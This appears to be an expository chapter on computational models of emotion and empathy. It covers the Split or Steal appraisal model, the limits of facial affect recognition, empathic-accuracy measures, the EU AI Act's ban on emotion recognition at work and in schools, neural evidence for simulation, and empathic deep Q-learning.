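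*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) uses a game from the British television show *Golden Balls* in which players can betray each other. Two players, here called Arthur and Bella, talk in front of an audience about a pot of money and usually promise to share it. Each then secretly chooses "split" or "steal". If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

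A player who cared only about money would always steal, since stealing pays double if the other player splits and costs nothing if the other player steals. Yet people on the show split about half the time. An observer therefore needs other motives to make sense of Arthur when he splits, and the program's first job is to infer them. It uses inverse planning, like the food-truck program, with this expected utility for each of Arthur's choices:

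E[U(a)] = Σ π(b) × [m × ν(money − expected money) − g × ν(amount ahead) − d × ν(amount behind)]

The sum runs over Bella's two possible choices, and π(b) is how likely Arthur thinks each one is. The weight m is how much he cares about money, g is how much he dislikes getting more than Bella, and d is how much he dislikes getting less. Stanley and colleagues called similar weights guilt and envy, but in this program guilt and envy are emotions that come later. ν is a kind of logarithm, so each extra dollar counts for less as the sums get larger. "Expected money" is what Arthur hoped to win before he learned the size of the pot.

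Arthur is also on television, so he may care what the audience will think of him. The program adds three reputation terms to the utility of each choice:

− rₘ × ν(M × pot) + r₉ × ν(G × pot) + r_d × ν(D × pot)

M, G and D are the values of m, g and d that Arthur thinks people will attribute to him after seeing his choice, and the r weights measure how much he cares about each impression. The signs mean he wants to seem less greedy, more reluctant to take an unfair share, and harder to exploit. To calculate M, G and D, the program has to simulate an observer watching Arthur and use that observer's conclusions in Arthur's plan. The program then uses softmax and Bayes' rule to convert his actual choice into probabilities for all six weights and for his belief about Bella.

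Houlihan and colleagues compared the program's inferences at this step with the ratings of people who saw a single choice and judged the player's motives. The inferences matched the main pattern in the ratings. People rated a player who split as less interested in money than one who stole, more averse to coming out ahead, and less averse to coming out behind.

### Arthur's disappointment

The program next works out how Arthur would appraise the result. It computes the utility he achieved and the prediction error, much as in the lottery. It also compares the result with two counterfactuals: what he would have had if Bella had chosen differently, and what he would have had if he had chosen differently himself.

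An example that counts only money, in plain dollars, shows how these differ. Suppose the pot is $100, Arthur splits, and he is 70% sure that Bella will split too. He expects 0.7 × $50 + 0.3 × $0 = $35. Bella steals, so he gets nothing, and his prediction error is −$35. He would have had $50 if Bella had split, but still nothing if he had stolen, because both would then have stolen.

The table gives the same calculation for all four results, keeping his confidence in Bella at 70% throughout.

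| Result | Arthur gets | He expected | Prediction error | Gain if Bella had chosen differently | Gain if Arthur had chosen differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both split | $50 | $35 | +$15 | −$50 | +$50 |
| Arthur splits, Bella steals | $0 | $35 | −$35 | +$50 | $0 |
| Arthur steals, Bella splits | $100 | $70 | +$30 | −$100 | −$50 |
| Both steal | $0 | $70 | −$70 | +$100 | $0 |

Psychologists link disappointment to the thought that events outside a person's control could have gone better, and regret to the thought that the person could have acted better. In the second row, all the money Arthur missed depended on Bella's choice, so he has reason to be disappointed in her. As far as money goes, he has no reason to regret splitting. The full program also weights each comparison by how likely the alternative was. For Bella's choice, this gives 0.7 × $50 = $35. The comparison for Arthur's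 own choice is zero at any weight, so it still produces no regret.

The other rows show that money alone doesn't explain observers' predictions. When Arthur steals and Bella splits, observers expect him to feel guilty, even though splitting would have left him $50 worse off. They also expect him to feel more regret when both steal than when he splits and she steals, although a different choice would have won him nothing in either case. When both steal, then, they can't be imagining that he regrets losing money he could have won by splitting. They might imagine that he regrets showing a television audience he was willing to cheat her.

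The full program therefore repeats the calculations for fairness and reputation. It also measures how unexpected Bella's choice was, which brings the total to 19 appraisals.

### From 19 appraisals to 20 emotions

The last step converts the appraisals into emotion words. Houlihan and colleagues didn't define the words in advance. They collected ratings from 554 people who had watched a clip of two players negotiating. Each person then saw eight results, with a photograph of a player and a pot of between $2 and $207,365, and rated how strongly the player would feel each of 20 emotions, including envy, guilt, relief, gratitude and joy. The program learned a set of weights for each emotion:

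intensity = σ(0.4 × (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w₁₉A₁₉) + b)

The A terms are the appraisals, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The fitting method pushed weights towards zero unless the data supported them, so that each emotion would depend on only some of the appraisals.

The learned weights are fairly easy to interpret, and their pattern is different for each of the 20 emotions. Gratitude rises when a player wins more than she expected and when her opponent could have taken everything but didn't. It falls if she wants people to see her as a fierce competitor. Envy rises when a player who hates getting less than his opponent ends up further behind than he expected, and would have been closer if his opponent had chosen differently.

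The researchers then tested the program on ratings from 1,512 other people, who judged 20 invented players, each with a photograph and a short description such as "Software engineer at Google". They scored agreement with a measure that equals 1 when predictions match ratings perfectly and, unlike ordinary correlation, penalises predictions that are consistently too high or too low. They compared the full program with two reduced versions. One treated players' choices as random, and therefore as no evidence of their motives. The other predicted emotions only from the value of the money won and the prediction error about money.

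| Program | Agreement on emotions | Agreement on how players differ from an unspecified player |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Choices reveal no motives | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Money won and expected only | 0.66 | 0.12 |

Removing inverse planning lowered the overall score only moderately, because the result of the game is informative even without a theory of why people made their choices. It made predictions of particular emotions much worse. Observers thought players were most surprised when they had split and their opponent had stolen, which makes sense if people rarely split unless they expect the other player to do the same. The reduced version ignored the reasons for players' choices, so it failed to capture the surprise ratings at all.

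The money-only program did badly on envy, guilt, gratitude and respect, as expected. But its low score makes social motives look more important than they are, because this version also lacked the counterfactual comparisons about money. It had only two appraisals, while the full program had 19. The ratings of joy are more direct evidence that social motives matter. For a given pot, observers predicted about as much joy for a player who split and took half as for one who stole and took twice as much. They expected more joy from a bigger pot, so they weren't ignoring the money.

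The last column of the table shows whether each program could predict that two people would react differently to the same result. For example, observers thought the software engineer would mind being cheated more than a city councilman about to run for higher office would, and would feel more envy. The full program reproduced some of these differences, but Houlihan and colleagues had given it other people's ratings of what each player cared about and expected, so it didn't have to infer what a Google engineer might want. They had chosen the descriptions hoping to evoke stereotypes, but observers often disagreed about how a given player would differ from the rest.

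### Predicted guilt and felt guilt

Nobody in these experiments asked players how they felt after stealing the pot. Houlihan and colleagues say they are modelling the observers' intuitive theory, not testing whether it is right. If most people who steal on *Golden Balls* actually feel triumphant, the program's predictions are as wrong as the observers' predictions.

Houlihan and colleagues note that people predict emotions accurately in some situations and make systematic mistakes in others. Researchers can measure how often observers are right by using recordings that come with the targets' own reports. Some evidence suggests that appraisals are informative about felt emotions as well as predicted ones. Houlihan and colleagues cite an earlier program that used people's ratings of 25 appraisals for each of 6,000 real events to guess which of 14 emotion words the person involved had chosen.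 It was right 51% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

There may also be more than one intuitive theory of emotion to model. *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing* (Ong, Soh and colleagues, 2019) points out that people's ideas about what causes shame, and what it leads to, vary between cultures. Ideas about emotion also vary with mood and mental illness. Weights that a program learned from one group of online participants might therefore fit another group badly, whether or not either group is right.

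### Outside the studio

The choices, the pot and the rules describe a round of Split or Steal almost completely. Most events in life don't come with such a short description, and Houlihan and colleagues expect the relevant facts to be much harder to extract from them. The program also covers only reactions to a known result, so it leaves out hope and fear about what might still happen.

Numbers on a scale also leave out what an emotion is about. Ong and colleagues give the example of John, whose anger rates 6 out of 7. He is angry at somebody or something, and anyone trying to calm him down would need to know who or what. The Split or Steal program has the same limitation. Its appraisals distinguish Bella's choice from Arthur's, but its disappointment score for Arthur doesn't record whom he is disappointed in. Ong and colleagues suggest writing appraisal as code that returns an emotion and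 its target. They rebuilt the lottery model in a programming language suited to this, and their version could also generate a face to go with a given win, but they had not yet built the part that attaches the target.

The Split or Steal program stops at predicting emotions, but in life emotions also change what people do next. *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* (Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad, 2022) describes a model in which emotions can alter a person's goals. Personality strengthens or weakens the emotions, so an extrovert gets more excited about a birthday present than an introvert does. The researchers fitted the model separately to each of 15 people, a small sample, and report precise predictions.

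More recent work extends these ideas beyond games. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) cites the Split or Steal program and applies inverse planning to relationships. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) tests language models on short stories that vary the outcome and the appraisal, with few explicit signs of emotion.

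## Recordings of expressions, checked against onlookers' labels and the person's own report

Nobody asked the players on *Golden Balls* how they felt, so the Split or Steal program could only learn what viewers expected them to feel. Researchers with a video of someone's face, voice and body can ask that person what she was feeling at a particular moment. They usually ask onlookers instead, because onlookers are cheaper and easier to find.

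### How to make a program that reads emotions

Affect recognition means assigning an emotional state to a person based on their face, voice, posture, words or setting. To build a program that does this, a team collects recordings, often thousands of short clips, and pays people to label them. The labellers choose a word such as "angry" from a list, or rate how pleasant the feeling seems. Where they disagree, the team typically keeps the majority's answer or the average. During training, the program predicts a label for each clip, and an algorithm adjusts the program's settings to bring the predictions closer to the labellers' answers. The team then tests the program on clips not used in training and counts how often its predictions match the labels.

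Researchers usually call the result "accuracy", but it measures agreement with the labellers. Suppose the labels match what the people in the clips would say about themselves 70% of the time, and the program matches the labels 90% of the time, which gives it a published score of 90%. The program would agree with the people themselves in 60% of clips if it differed from the labels only where they were right, or in 80% if it differed only where they were wrong and matched the people's own reports in those clips.

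Some programs aim only to identify movements. The Facial Action Coding System, which psychologists use to describe faces, gives each visible movement a number (12 is a pull on the corners of the lips) without assigning it a meaning. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that programs matched expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed, front-facing pictures. In a 2017 contest, 38 programs trained on a million images scored below 83% on less controlled ones. Newer programs may well do better, but even a perfect one would establish only which movements a face made.

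### How often people make the expected face

In their review, Barrett and colleagues test what they call the common view, which is that people scowl in anger, smile in happiness and so on, reliably enough for an observer to infer the feeling from the face. In a typical experiment, participants watch a film clip or hear about an event that should provoke a certain emotion. The researchers check that it did, usually by asking the participants, and record how their faces move.

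The largest analysis in the review pools 76 such studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, and the average for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%. The correlation between how strongly they made the face and how strongly they felt the emotion averaged 0.31, which is better than chance. A scowl is therefore some evidence of anger, but a program that relied on scowls alone would miss most anger.

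How reliably a scowl indicates anger also depends on how often people scowl when they aren't angry. Suppose a woman is angry in 50 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 22% of those, or 11 times. If she also scowls in 5% of the other 950 moments, perhaps because she is concentrating, that adds about 48 scowls, and fewer than one in five of her scowls indicates anger. If she scowls in only 1% of the other moments, about half of her scowls indicate anger. The two cases call for very different programs, but most published studies don't report how often people scowl when they aren't angry, so we can't use them to tell which case is closer to the truth.

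Studies outside the laboratory give similar results. One research group filmed judo fighters who had just won their matches and looked for the Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and is supposed to signal real happiness. In the first study, 8 of 55 winners smiled this way, and in the second, 25 of 119 did. Interaction with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' own reports of happiness.

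People make the expected faces much more consistently when researchers ask them to pose. In studies that Barrett and colleagues review, students in Canada, Gabon, China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States posed the expressions they thought they made when they felt each emotion. Their poses for anger, fear and surprise agreed fairly well across countries, but nobody compared the poses with what the same students' faces did when they were really angry or afraid. A program trained on posed pictures may therefore learn what people believe an angry face looks like, which is another intuitive theory that may be wrong.

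These beliefs also vary from place to place. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea reliably read the wide-eyed, gasping face, which is supposed to show fear, as a threat. When Barrett and colleagues wrote, no published study had measured how people in small, remote societies spontaneously move their faces during emotional events.

### Replies to the review

Defenders of the older approach say it never required expressions to match emotions perfectly. On their account, each emotion has a typical expression, or prototype, and people depart from it for reasons separate from the emotion. *When You're Smiling* lists among these reasons suppressing an expression, social rules about what to display, and culture. On this view, a bereaved waiter who smiles at customers would have a sad expression that his job prevents him from showing.

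This theory of where expressions come from could be right, but it doesn't help much with building a program. If the waiter smiles, the camera records a smile whether or not he is holding back a natural frown. The programmer needs to know how often people show what they feel, and the 22% figure is directly relevant to that.

A better objection is that laboratory emotions are mild. A short film clip may produce a faint sadness that barely moves the face, so the average could understate how much stronger emotions, such as those at a funeral, show on the face. The judo fighters are evidence against this, since winning a match isn't a mild event and most of them still didn't produce the smile. But they are evidence only about happiness, and the objection may still hold for grief or terror.

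Other critics complain that the review is too narrow. In *Mapping the Passions* (2019), published alongside it, Cowen, Sauter and colleagues argue that researchers should study many more than six emotions, and voices and bodies as well as faces. Barrett and colleagues had looked at the evidence on other emotions, which was much scarcer, and found nothing that weakened their conclusions. Some emotions may have no distinctive facial expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* gives jealousy, envy and regret as examples of emotions that observers may need context to recognise. This is a problem for affect recognition, because envy and regret were among the emotions that viewers expected on *Golden Balls*.

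Cowen also led a study that used machine learning on six million internet videos and found that similar expressions tend to accompany similar kinds of event in different parts of the world. Pocket's essay *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* objects that human raters supplied the labels the system learned from. The study is good evidence that faces people would call "amused" appear in predictable situations, but much weaker evidence about what the people in the videos felt.

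### What the setting adds

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analyses photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios. One group of volunteers rated which of 13 emotions each scenario would evoke, and coders recorded the actors' facial movements. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency, though they should be the easiest case for the common view because their job is to make feelings visible. Another group judged the photographs with and without the scenarios, and knowing the scenario changed their judgements of the same face.

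People can sometimes tell more from a person's body than from their face. Aviezer, Trope and Todorov (2012), in *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions, Discriminate Between Intense Positive and Negative Emotions*, showed people photographs of tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. Those who saw only the faces couldn't tell winners from losers, while those who saw only the bodies could. The score is an unusually clear standard for checking these answers, but it only shows who won the point, not how the players felt about it.

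Chen and Whitney (2019), in *Tracking the Affective State of Unseen Persons*, masked a character's face and body in silent film clips. Viewers who saw only the surroundings and the other people rated the hidden character's feelings from moment to moment, and their ratings closely matched those of viewers who could see everything. This is consistent with Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio's ranking of the situation above the expression. However, the experiment compares observers only with other observers, so if both groups relied mainly on the plot, they would agree even where it misled them.

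*Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes a theory that could explain how observers use face and setting together. In this theory, a person's appraisal of an event produces particular facial movements, and observers infer that appraisal before they name an emotion. A raised brow would suggest that something unexpected has happened, and the setting would help the observer judge whether it was welcome.

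### Feelings people hide

*Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can distinguish what people feel from what they show. In one example, a shop assistant hears a customer announce that he is going to steal a pair of shoes, and the assistant politely offers him a different size. The reference answer is that the assistant feels surprised and anxious but acts friendly to avoid a confrontation.

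The test covers four ways of managing a display of emotion: showing less than one feels, showing more, showing a different emotion, and showing an emotion when one feels none. It contains 3,746 questions about 646 videos, some on what a character feels and shows, and others on the causes and effects. Two people who each answered 50 questions of every type averaged 79 out of 100. On the same questions GPT-5, which was no longer OpenAI's newest model, scored 59. The gap was widest on questions about whether and how a character was managing a display, where the people scored 72 and GPT-5 scored 42. On the full test, models built specifically to read emotions did worse than general-purpose ones, partly because the scoring program couldn't read the format of many of their answers.

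Li and colleagues also picked 58 moments when the recorded feeling and display differed, and had GPT-5 describe the clips without telling it about the mismatch. Its descriptions named the recorded feeling in 50% of cases and gave the display as the feeling in 19%. The rest contained another error or left the feeling out. When the researchers added written appraisals of what the events meant to each character, those two figures changed to 60% and 7%. With the appraisals, another model, Qwen3-VL, almost stopped giving the display as the feeling, but many of its new answers were wrong in other ways.

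The models also made the opposite mistake. When the reference answer was that a character was hiding nothing, three of the systems classified the character as controlling their expression to some degree in 76% to 96% of cases. A program with this bias would do well on clips chosen for their hidden feelings, but in ordinary conversation it would repeatedly mistake cheerful people for people hiding sadness.

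The reference answers are a bigger problem. An AI model drafted descriptions of what each character felt, and human annotators corrected them. Despite the "real-world" in the title, two of the three collections that supplied the clips consist of movie scenes, so for many clips there is no real feeling to identify. In one clip, a woman laughs at the mention of a reality show and calls it garbage. The answer key lists her feeling as disgust and her expression as happiness. That is a sensible reading, but she might just as well be enjoying herself, as people often do when they criticize something. The test shows that GPT-5 agrees with a careful human viewer's interpretation of such scenes less than another human does, but it can't show how often GPT-5 or the human is right about a real person.

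### A robot that learned from smiles

Elahe Bagheri and colleagues had earlier used recognised emotions to guide a robot's responses. During a memory game, the robot learned from players' faces which comforting remarks to make. Twenty-eight people took part.

With this design, nobody has to specify in advance which remarks comfort which players, because the robot can try a remark, see how the player responds and adjust. But it learns the right remarks only if it can tell from players' faces how they feel. The judo fighters smiled when they had an audience, and a player may also smile at a robot's remark to be polite or because a talking robot is funny. The robot would then learn to repeat remarks that make people smile while they are still annoyed about losing. A researcher could check for this by asking players how they felt after each remark and comparing their answers with their expressions.

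### Asking the person in the video

Empathic accuracy is how closely an observer's judgement of a person's thoughts and feelings matches that person's own report. William Ickes and colleagues developed the classic measure around 1990. They film two people talking and then play the recording to one of them, the target. She stops it wherever she remembers having had a thought or feeling and writes it down. An observer later watches the same recording, which pauses at the same points, and writes down what he thinks she was thinking or feeling.

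Raters compare the two lists and give each guess 2 points if it says essentially the same as the target's entry, 1 if it is similar and 0 if it is different. With ten pauses the maximum is 20, so 6 points is a score of 30%. Strangers typically score around 20% and close friends around 30%. These scores aren't comparable with the 90% that a program might score on labelled clips, because the program chooses from a short list of words, whereas the observer has to come up with something like "she's worried that he thinks she's showing off".

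Effort also affects the scores. In one study of couples, women read their partners better than men did, but the difference was much smaller when the researchers offered money for correct answers. A low score may therefore mean that the observer wasn't trying hard.

Writing down thoughts captures only a few moments, whereas *It Takes Two* (Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner, 2008) tracked feelings continuously. Targets talked on camera about emotional events in their lives, then watched the video and moved a slider to show how good or bad they had felt at each moment. Observers watched the same video and used the slider to rate how they thought the target had felt. The accuracy score is the correlation between the two sets of ratings, often around 0.5 in studies of this kind. Observers who described themselves as emotionally empathic were more accurate only when the target was expressive, so accuracy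 depends on the target as well as the observer. In later work, the same researchers removed either the sound or the picture. Observers did worse with the picture alone than with the sound alone, which is one more reason not to build a program around the face.

Desmond Ong and colleagues, including Zaki, made recordings of this type available to programmers in 2019 as the Stanford Emotional Narratives Dataset. It contains 193 videos of people telling unscripted stories about their lives. The best programs tested on it predicted onlookers' average rating about as well as an individual onlooker did. The programs were again judged against onlookers' ratings, although the storytellers had also rated their own videos. A programmer who wanted to predict how the storytellers felt could train a program on the storytellers' ratings instead.

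### Two observers, two answers

Even when everyone accepts the target's report as the standard, who counts as accurate can depend on how accuracy is measured. Suppose a target rates her mood at five moments, with higher numbers meaning a better mood, and two observers try to match her ratings.

| | Ratings | Correlation with the target | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2, 4, 6, 4, 2 | | |
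| Observer A | 4, 6, 8, 6, 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Observer B | 4, 3, 4, 3, 4 | −0.22 | 1.6 |

Observer A always rates her two points too high but follows every rise and fall in her own ratings, so his ratings correlate perfectly with hers. Observer B's ratings tend to fall slightly when hers rise, yet they are closer to hers on average.

The two measures answer different questions. A's ratings are a good guide to which part of the story upset her, but they might mislead somebody who has to decide whether she is miserable enough to need help, since he rates her lowest moments 4 and she rates them 2. Correlation ignores differences in how people use a scale, which is useful because one person's 4 may mean the same as another's 6, but it also ignores real mistakes that shift the ratings in the same way.

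Average error has a worse weakness because it can favour an observer who never watched the video. If he answered 4 every time, his average error would be only 1.2, lower than A's or B's. His correlation would be undefined because his answers don't vary. Houlihan and colleagues avoided some of these problems with a measure that penalises predictions for being consistently too high or too low. One such measure, the concordance correlation, gives A 0.53 and B −0.13. If a report gives only one number for a program's empathic accuracy, readers can't tell which of these observers the program resembles.

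### Imagining what someone feels, or asking

People often advise each other to imagine being in another person's situation. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments testing whether this makes observers more accurate. The experiments compared participants who were told to adopt another person's perspective with participants who had no such instruction. The tasks included reading emotions from faces and postures, telling fake smiles from real ones, spotting lies and predicting a spouse's preferences.

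Most people asked beforehand expected the advice to work, but the experiments found no consistent benefit for strangers, friends or spouses. Americans for Ben-Gurion University quotes Eyal in *Don't Assume How Someone is Feeling, Just Ask* as saying, "If anything, perspective taking decreased accuracy overall while occasionally increasing confidence in judgment." Participants who tried to take the other person's perspective relied less on their own opinions, but the judgments they made instead were no more accurate.

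This is probably because imagination supplies no new facts, so a husband who imagines being his wife still knows only what he knew before. In the final experiment, people who could talk to the other person about her opinions before predicting them became more accurate. This is unsurprising, since they had more or less heard the answers, but it makes the comparison useful in practice. Yet people who have had such a conversation are no more confident in their judgement than people who have only imagined the other's view, so they may not realise how much it helped.

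Nautilus' *Taking Another Person's Perspective Doesn't Help You Understand Them* points out that taking another's perspective may still make people kinder or less prejudiced. Participants who weren't told to take the other person's perspective may also have done so anyway, in which case the experiments show only that trying harder doesn't improve understanding.

The results suggest that a program may gain more from asking a question than from reasoning longer about the same clip. In the story experiment that Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio planned, the model could ask the writer questions, but their robot example, like nearly every system in this section, could only observe.

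### Can people be wrong about their own feelings?

These methods all treat the target's own report as the right answer, but there are good reasons to doubt it. People with alexithymia have trouble putting their feelings into words. Barrett and colleagues add that a person can have an emotion without noticing it. In the video procedures, the target reports her feelings afterwards, while watching herself. If she knows that the conversation ended badly, she may remember being uneasy from the start even if she wasn't.

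People also have reasons to misreport their feelings. The friend who lost her job might tell a former colleague that she is fine and tell her sister the same evening that she felt humiliated. Both are self-reports, and a program trained on the first would learn what people are willing to say to colleagues. The same problem arises when researchers score language models against first-person accounts.

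According to the review, no measurement of the body can at present establish what a person is feeling. The skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same in anger, and patterns of brain activity that separate emotions in one study generally fail to do so in others. The search for a better measurement is also circular, because researchers have to know which participants are angry before they can find out what anger does to the body, and they usually identify those participants by asking them.

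In most cases, the target's report is still better evidence than the onlooker's label. She knows what she wanted and expected, while a stranger has to guess. According to appraisal theories, those wants and expectations are much of what produced the emotion. But other evidence can outweigh her report. If she says she wasn't nervous, but her hands were shaking and she had told a friend that morning that she was dreading the meeting, an observer may reasonably believe she was nervous. Researchers can make the report more reliable by asking in private, soon after the event and more than once.

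### The European ban at work and in schools

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has banned selling, putting into service or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. This rules out most cases in which an employer or school might use a camera instead of asking people how they feel, or because it suspects they would not answer truthfully.

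The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking, and the European Commission's guidelines apply the same limit to the ban. The ban therefore doesn't cover a program that infers an employee's mood from the wording of her emails. It also doesn't cover one that detects tiredness in a pilot, because the Act doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions. A program may also detect that somebody is smiling, as long as it doesn't infer that she is happy. Outside work and education, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but treats it as high-risk and requires those who use it to inform the people concerned.

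Recital 44, which gives the reasons for the ban, says that expressions of emotion vary considerably between cultures and situations and even within one person. It lists the main shortcomings of these systems as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues had named the same three shortcomings, in the same order, in the research on faces. The recital also says that the systems can be intrusive and lead to discrimination, and that employers and schools have power over the people they would be watching.

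Better technology would weaken the scientific reason but could strengthen the worry about intrusion, because an employee has more to fear from a camera that correctly detects her contempt for her manager than from one that guesses at random.

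## Brain measurements and simulated agents: models of sharing another's feelings

Someone who hears that a friend has lost her job can work out how she feels from general knowledge about rent, parents and disappointment. They can also imagine losing their own job and notice how they react. Simulation theory holds that people understand others mainly in this second way, by imagining themselves in the other person's place and assuming that the other person feels the same. The philosopher Alvin Goldman is one of its best-known defenders.

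If the theory is right, the listener needs no intuitive theory of what causes sadness, because their own mind already turns bad news into sadness. But they will be wrong wherever the two people react differently. Ratings of food trucks and lottery wheels can't easily show whether observers use an intuitive theory or their own reactions, since both lead to similar judgments when observer and target are alike. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that people use the same brain mechanisms for their own experiences and for other people's.

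### Mirror neurons

In the early 1990s, researchers recording from single neurons in macaque monkeys found some that fired both when a monkey performed an action and when it watched someone else perform it. These mirror neurons were mainly in the ventral premotor cortex, which helps plan movements. According to the summary in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, about a third of them responded to the observed action alone. The rest responded when the two actions had the same goal or some other logical connection.

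Single-cell recording gives unusually direct evidence of overlap, because the same cell fires when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. But these cells respond to actions, and a monkey could recognise a grasping hand without knowing what its owner wants or feels. The overlap might also come from ordinary Hebbian learning, in which connections between neurons tend to strengthen when the neurons fire together. A monkey usually sees its own hand when it grasps something, so after enough grasping, the sight of anyone's hand might set off the same cell.

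The neuroscientist Marco Iacoboni, whose work Gonier and colleagues draw on, argues that mirror neurons underlie both imitation and empathy. Part of his evidence comes from studies in which participants did a simple task beside an actor who put on mannerisms. The researchers compared how often participants copied the mannerisms with their opinions of the actor. This is weak evidence about empathy, because people might copy someone because they like him or are watching him closely.

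### Pain felt and pain seen

Researchers can rarely put electrodes into human brains, so most of the human evidence comes from functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. In 2004, Tania Singer and colleagues scanned 16 women whose partners sat beside the scanner. A coloured signal told each woman whether she or her partner was about to get a painful electric shock. The anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex became more active in both cases. Areas that register where and how strongly something touches the body responded mainly to the woman's own pain. Singer and colleagues concluded that people share the unpleasantness of another person's pain without sharing the sensation.

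The overlap is less precise than in the monkeys. The smallest unit in such a scan typically contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two experiences can activate the same spot through different cells. The anterior insula is active during many other experiences, and the signals in both conditions may simply have made the women alert or worried.

In 2016, Anjali Krishnan and colleagues analysed the pattern of activity across the brain instead of comparing one area at a time. They applied painful heat to 28 people and showed them photographs of injured hands and feet. A program learned one pattern that tracked how much the heat hurt and another that tracked how bad the injuries seemed. Each pattern distinguished strong from weak pain of its own kind in people the program had not trained on, but did no better than chance with the other kind. These results are a serious problem for the idea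 that seeing pain is a fainter version of feeling it. They don't rule out a smaller shared component, and seeing a photograph of a stranger's injured foot may affect people differently from having a partner receive shocks a metre away.

A better test of simulation is to change people's own pain and see whether their response to other people's pain changes too. Markus Rütgen and colleagues did this in 2015 with 102 people, some of whom took a placebo they believed was a painkiller. The placebo reduced both their own pain and their empathy for another person's pain. In a further experiment, a drug that blocks opioids removed both effects. These results support the idea that empathy for pain depends partly on how people experience their own pain, although the placebo might have dulled unpleasant feelings in general.

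### What shared activity leaves open

Even perfect overlap would establish only a shared representation, in which the brain uses the same cells or signals for one's own state and someone else's. It would not show that the observer reads the other person correctly or wants to help, though people often take it as evidence of both. Singer's experiment tested neither, because the cue showed each woman who would be in pain, leaving her nothing to work out, and she had no way to stop the shock.

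Evidence from brain damage also suggests that emotional and cognitive empathy can be impaired separately. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2009 study by Simone Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues in which damage to one part of the frontal lobe mainly impaired emotional empathy and damage to another mainly impaired cognitive empathy. People who can feel an emotion may still not feel it in response to other people's trouble. A review that Gonier and colleagues discuss reports that psychopaths respond normally to a picture of a shark attacking them but abnormally to a crying baby.

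### Joining an emotion to a person

Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio base their guess about how the brain joins an emotion to a person on the "assembly calculus" of Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues. In this calculus, a group of neurons that fire together, called an assembly, represents an idea, and an operation called JOIN links two assemblies. When a toddler first strokes a dog, for example, the assembly for "dog" joins the one for "fuzzy", and each can later help activate the other.

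Recordings from epilepsy patients show something similar in single neurons. Gonier and colleagues give the example of a patient with one neuron that fired at a picture of Barack Obama and another that fired at the Eiffel Tower. After the patient saw a picture of the two together, the tower alone could make the "Obama" neuron fire for a while.

They suggest that empathy works in the same way. When a close friend loses a child, the observer knows how sad they would be in her place, and the assembly for sadness joins the assembly for the friend. This joining would explain cognitive empathy. Sometimes the activity also spreads to assemblies connected with the self, and the observer becomes sad too, which would explain affect sharing.

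Gonier and colleagues hope that researchers will one day identify both kinds of assembly and check whether they become active together. Joint activity wouldn't be enough to show that the observer judges the friend to be sad. "My friend is sad", "my friend makes me sad" and "I was sad when I last saw my friend" all connect the same person with the same emotion, but only the first attributes sadness to the friend. Researchers would also have to record the same neurons in all three situations and find a difference that a simple link can't explain. Disrupting the join should then stop the observer from judging the friend's mood, while leaving them able to recognise her and feel sad themselves.

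No one can yet run this test in full. Gonier and colleagues cite a study that looked for emotional assemblies by recording EEG while people listened to music, but EEG measures the summed activity of huge numbers of neurons through the scalp. They acknowledge that methods for identifying assemblies are still at an early stage.

### A robot that swaps places with a cat

Programmers can build a simulating agent without waiting for the neuroscience. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, adapted a standard method in which an agent learns by trial and error how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation. The expected reward is Q(s, a), where s is the situation and a is the action, and a neural network estimates it. After each move, the program adjusts the network towards this target:

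y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, and "max" picks the best next action a′. The discount γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. A second network chooses the agent's actions, and its target includes the other agent:

y_emp = w × y + (1 − w) × γ × max Q(s′_swapped, a′)

In s′_swapped, the agent and the other agent have changed places. The program estimates how much reward the agent would expect in the other's position. The weight w measures selfishness, from 1, where the agent considers only itself, to 0, where it considers only the other agent.

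Suppose a cleaning robot can push past a cat or go round it. Pushing past is worth 10 to the robot but leaves the cat in a position worth 0 by the robot's own standards. Going round is worth 9 and leaves the cat in a position worth 8. With w at 1, the robot pushes past. With w at 0.5, pushing past scores 5 and going round scores 8.5, so it goes round. (The figures for the cat already include the discount.)

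In the first experiment, a robot and a cat moved around a grid, and when they collided, their positions determined which one was harmed. The robot earned a point for each step it survived. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often but learned more slowly, partly because a selfish robot could make itself safe by getting rid of the cat. The less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming it. An ordinary robot that lost 100 points for each cat it harmed also learned to avoid the cat, but its programmers had to anticipate that harm.

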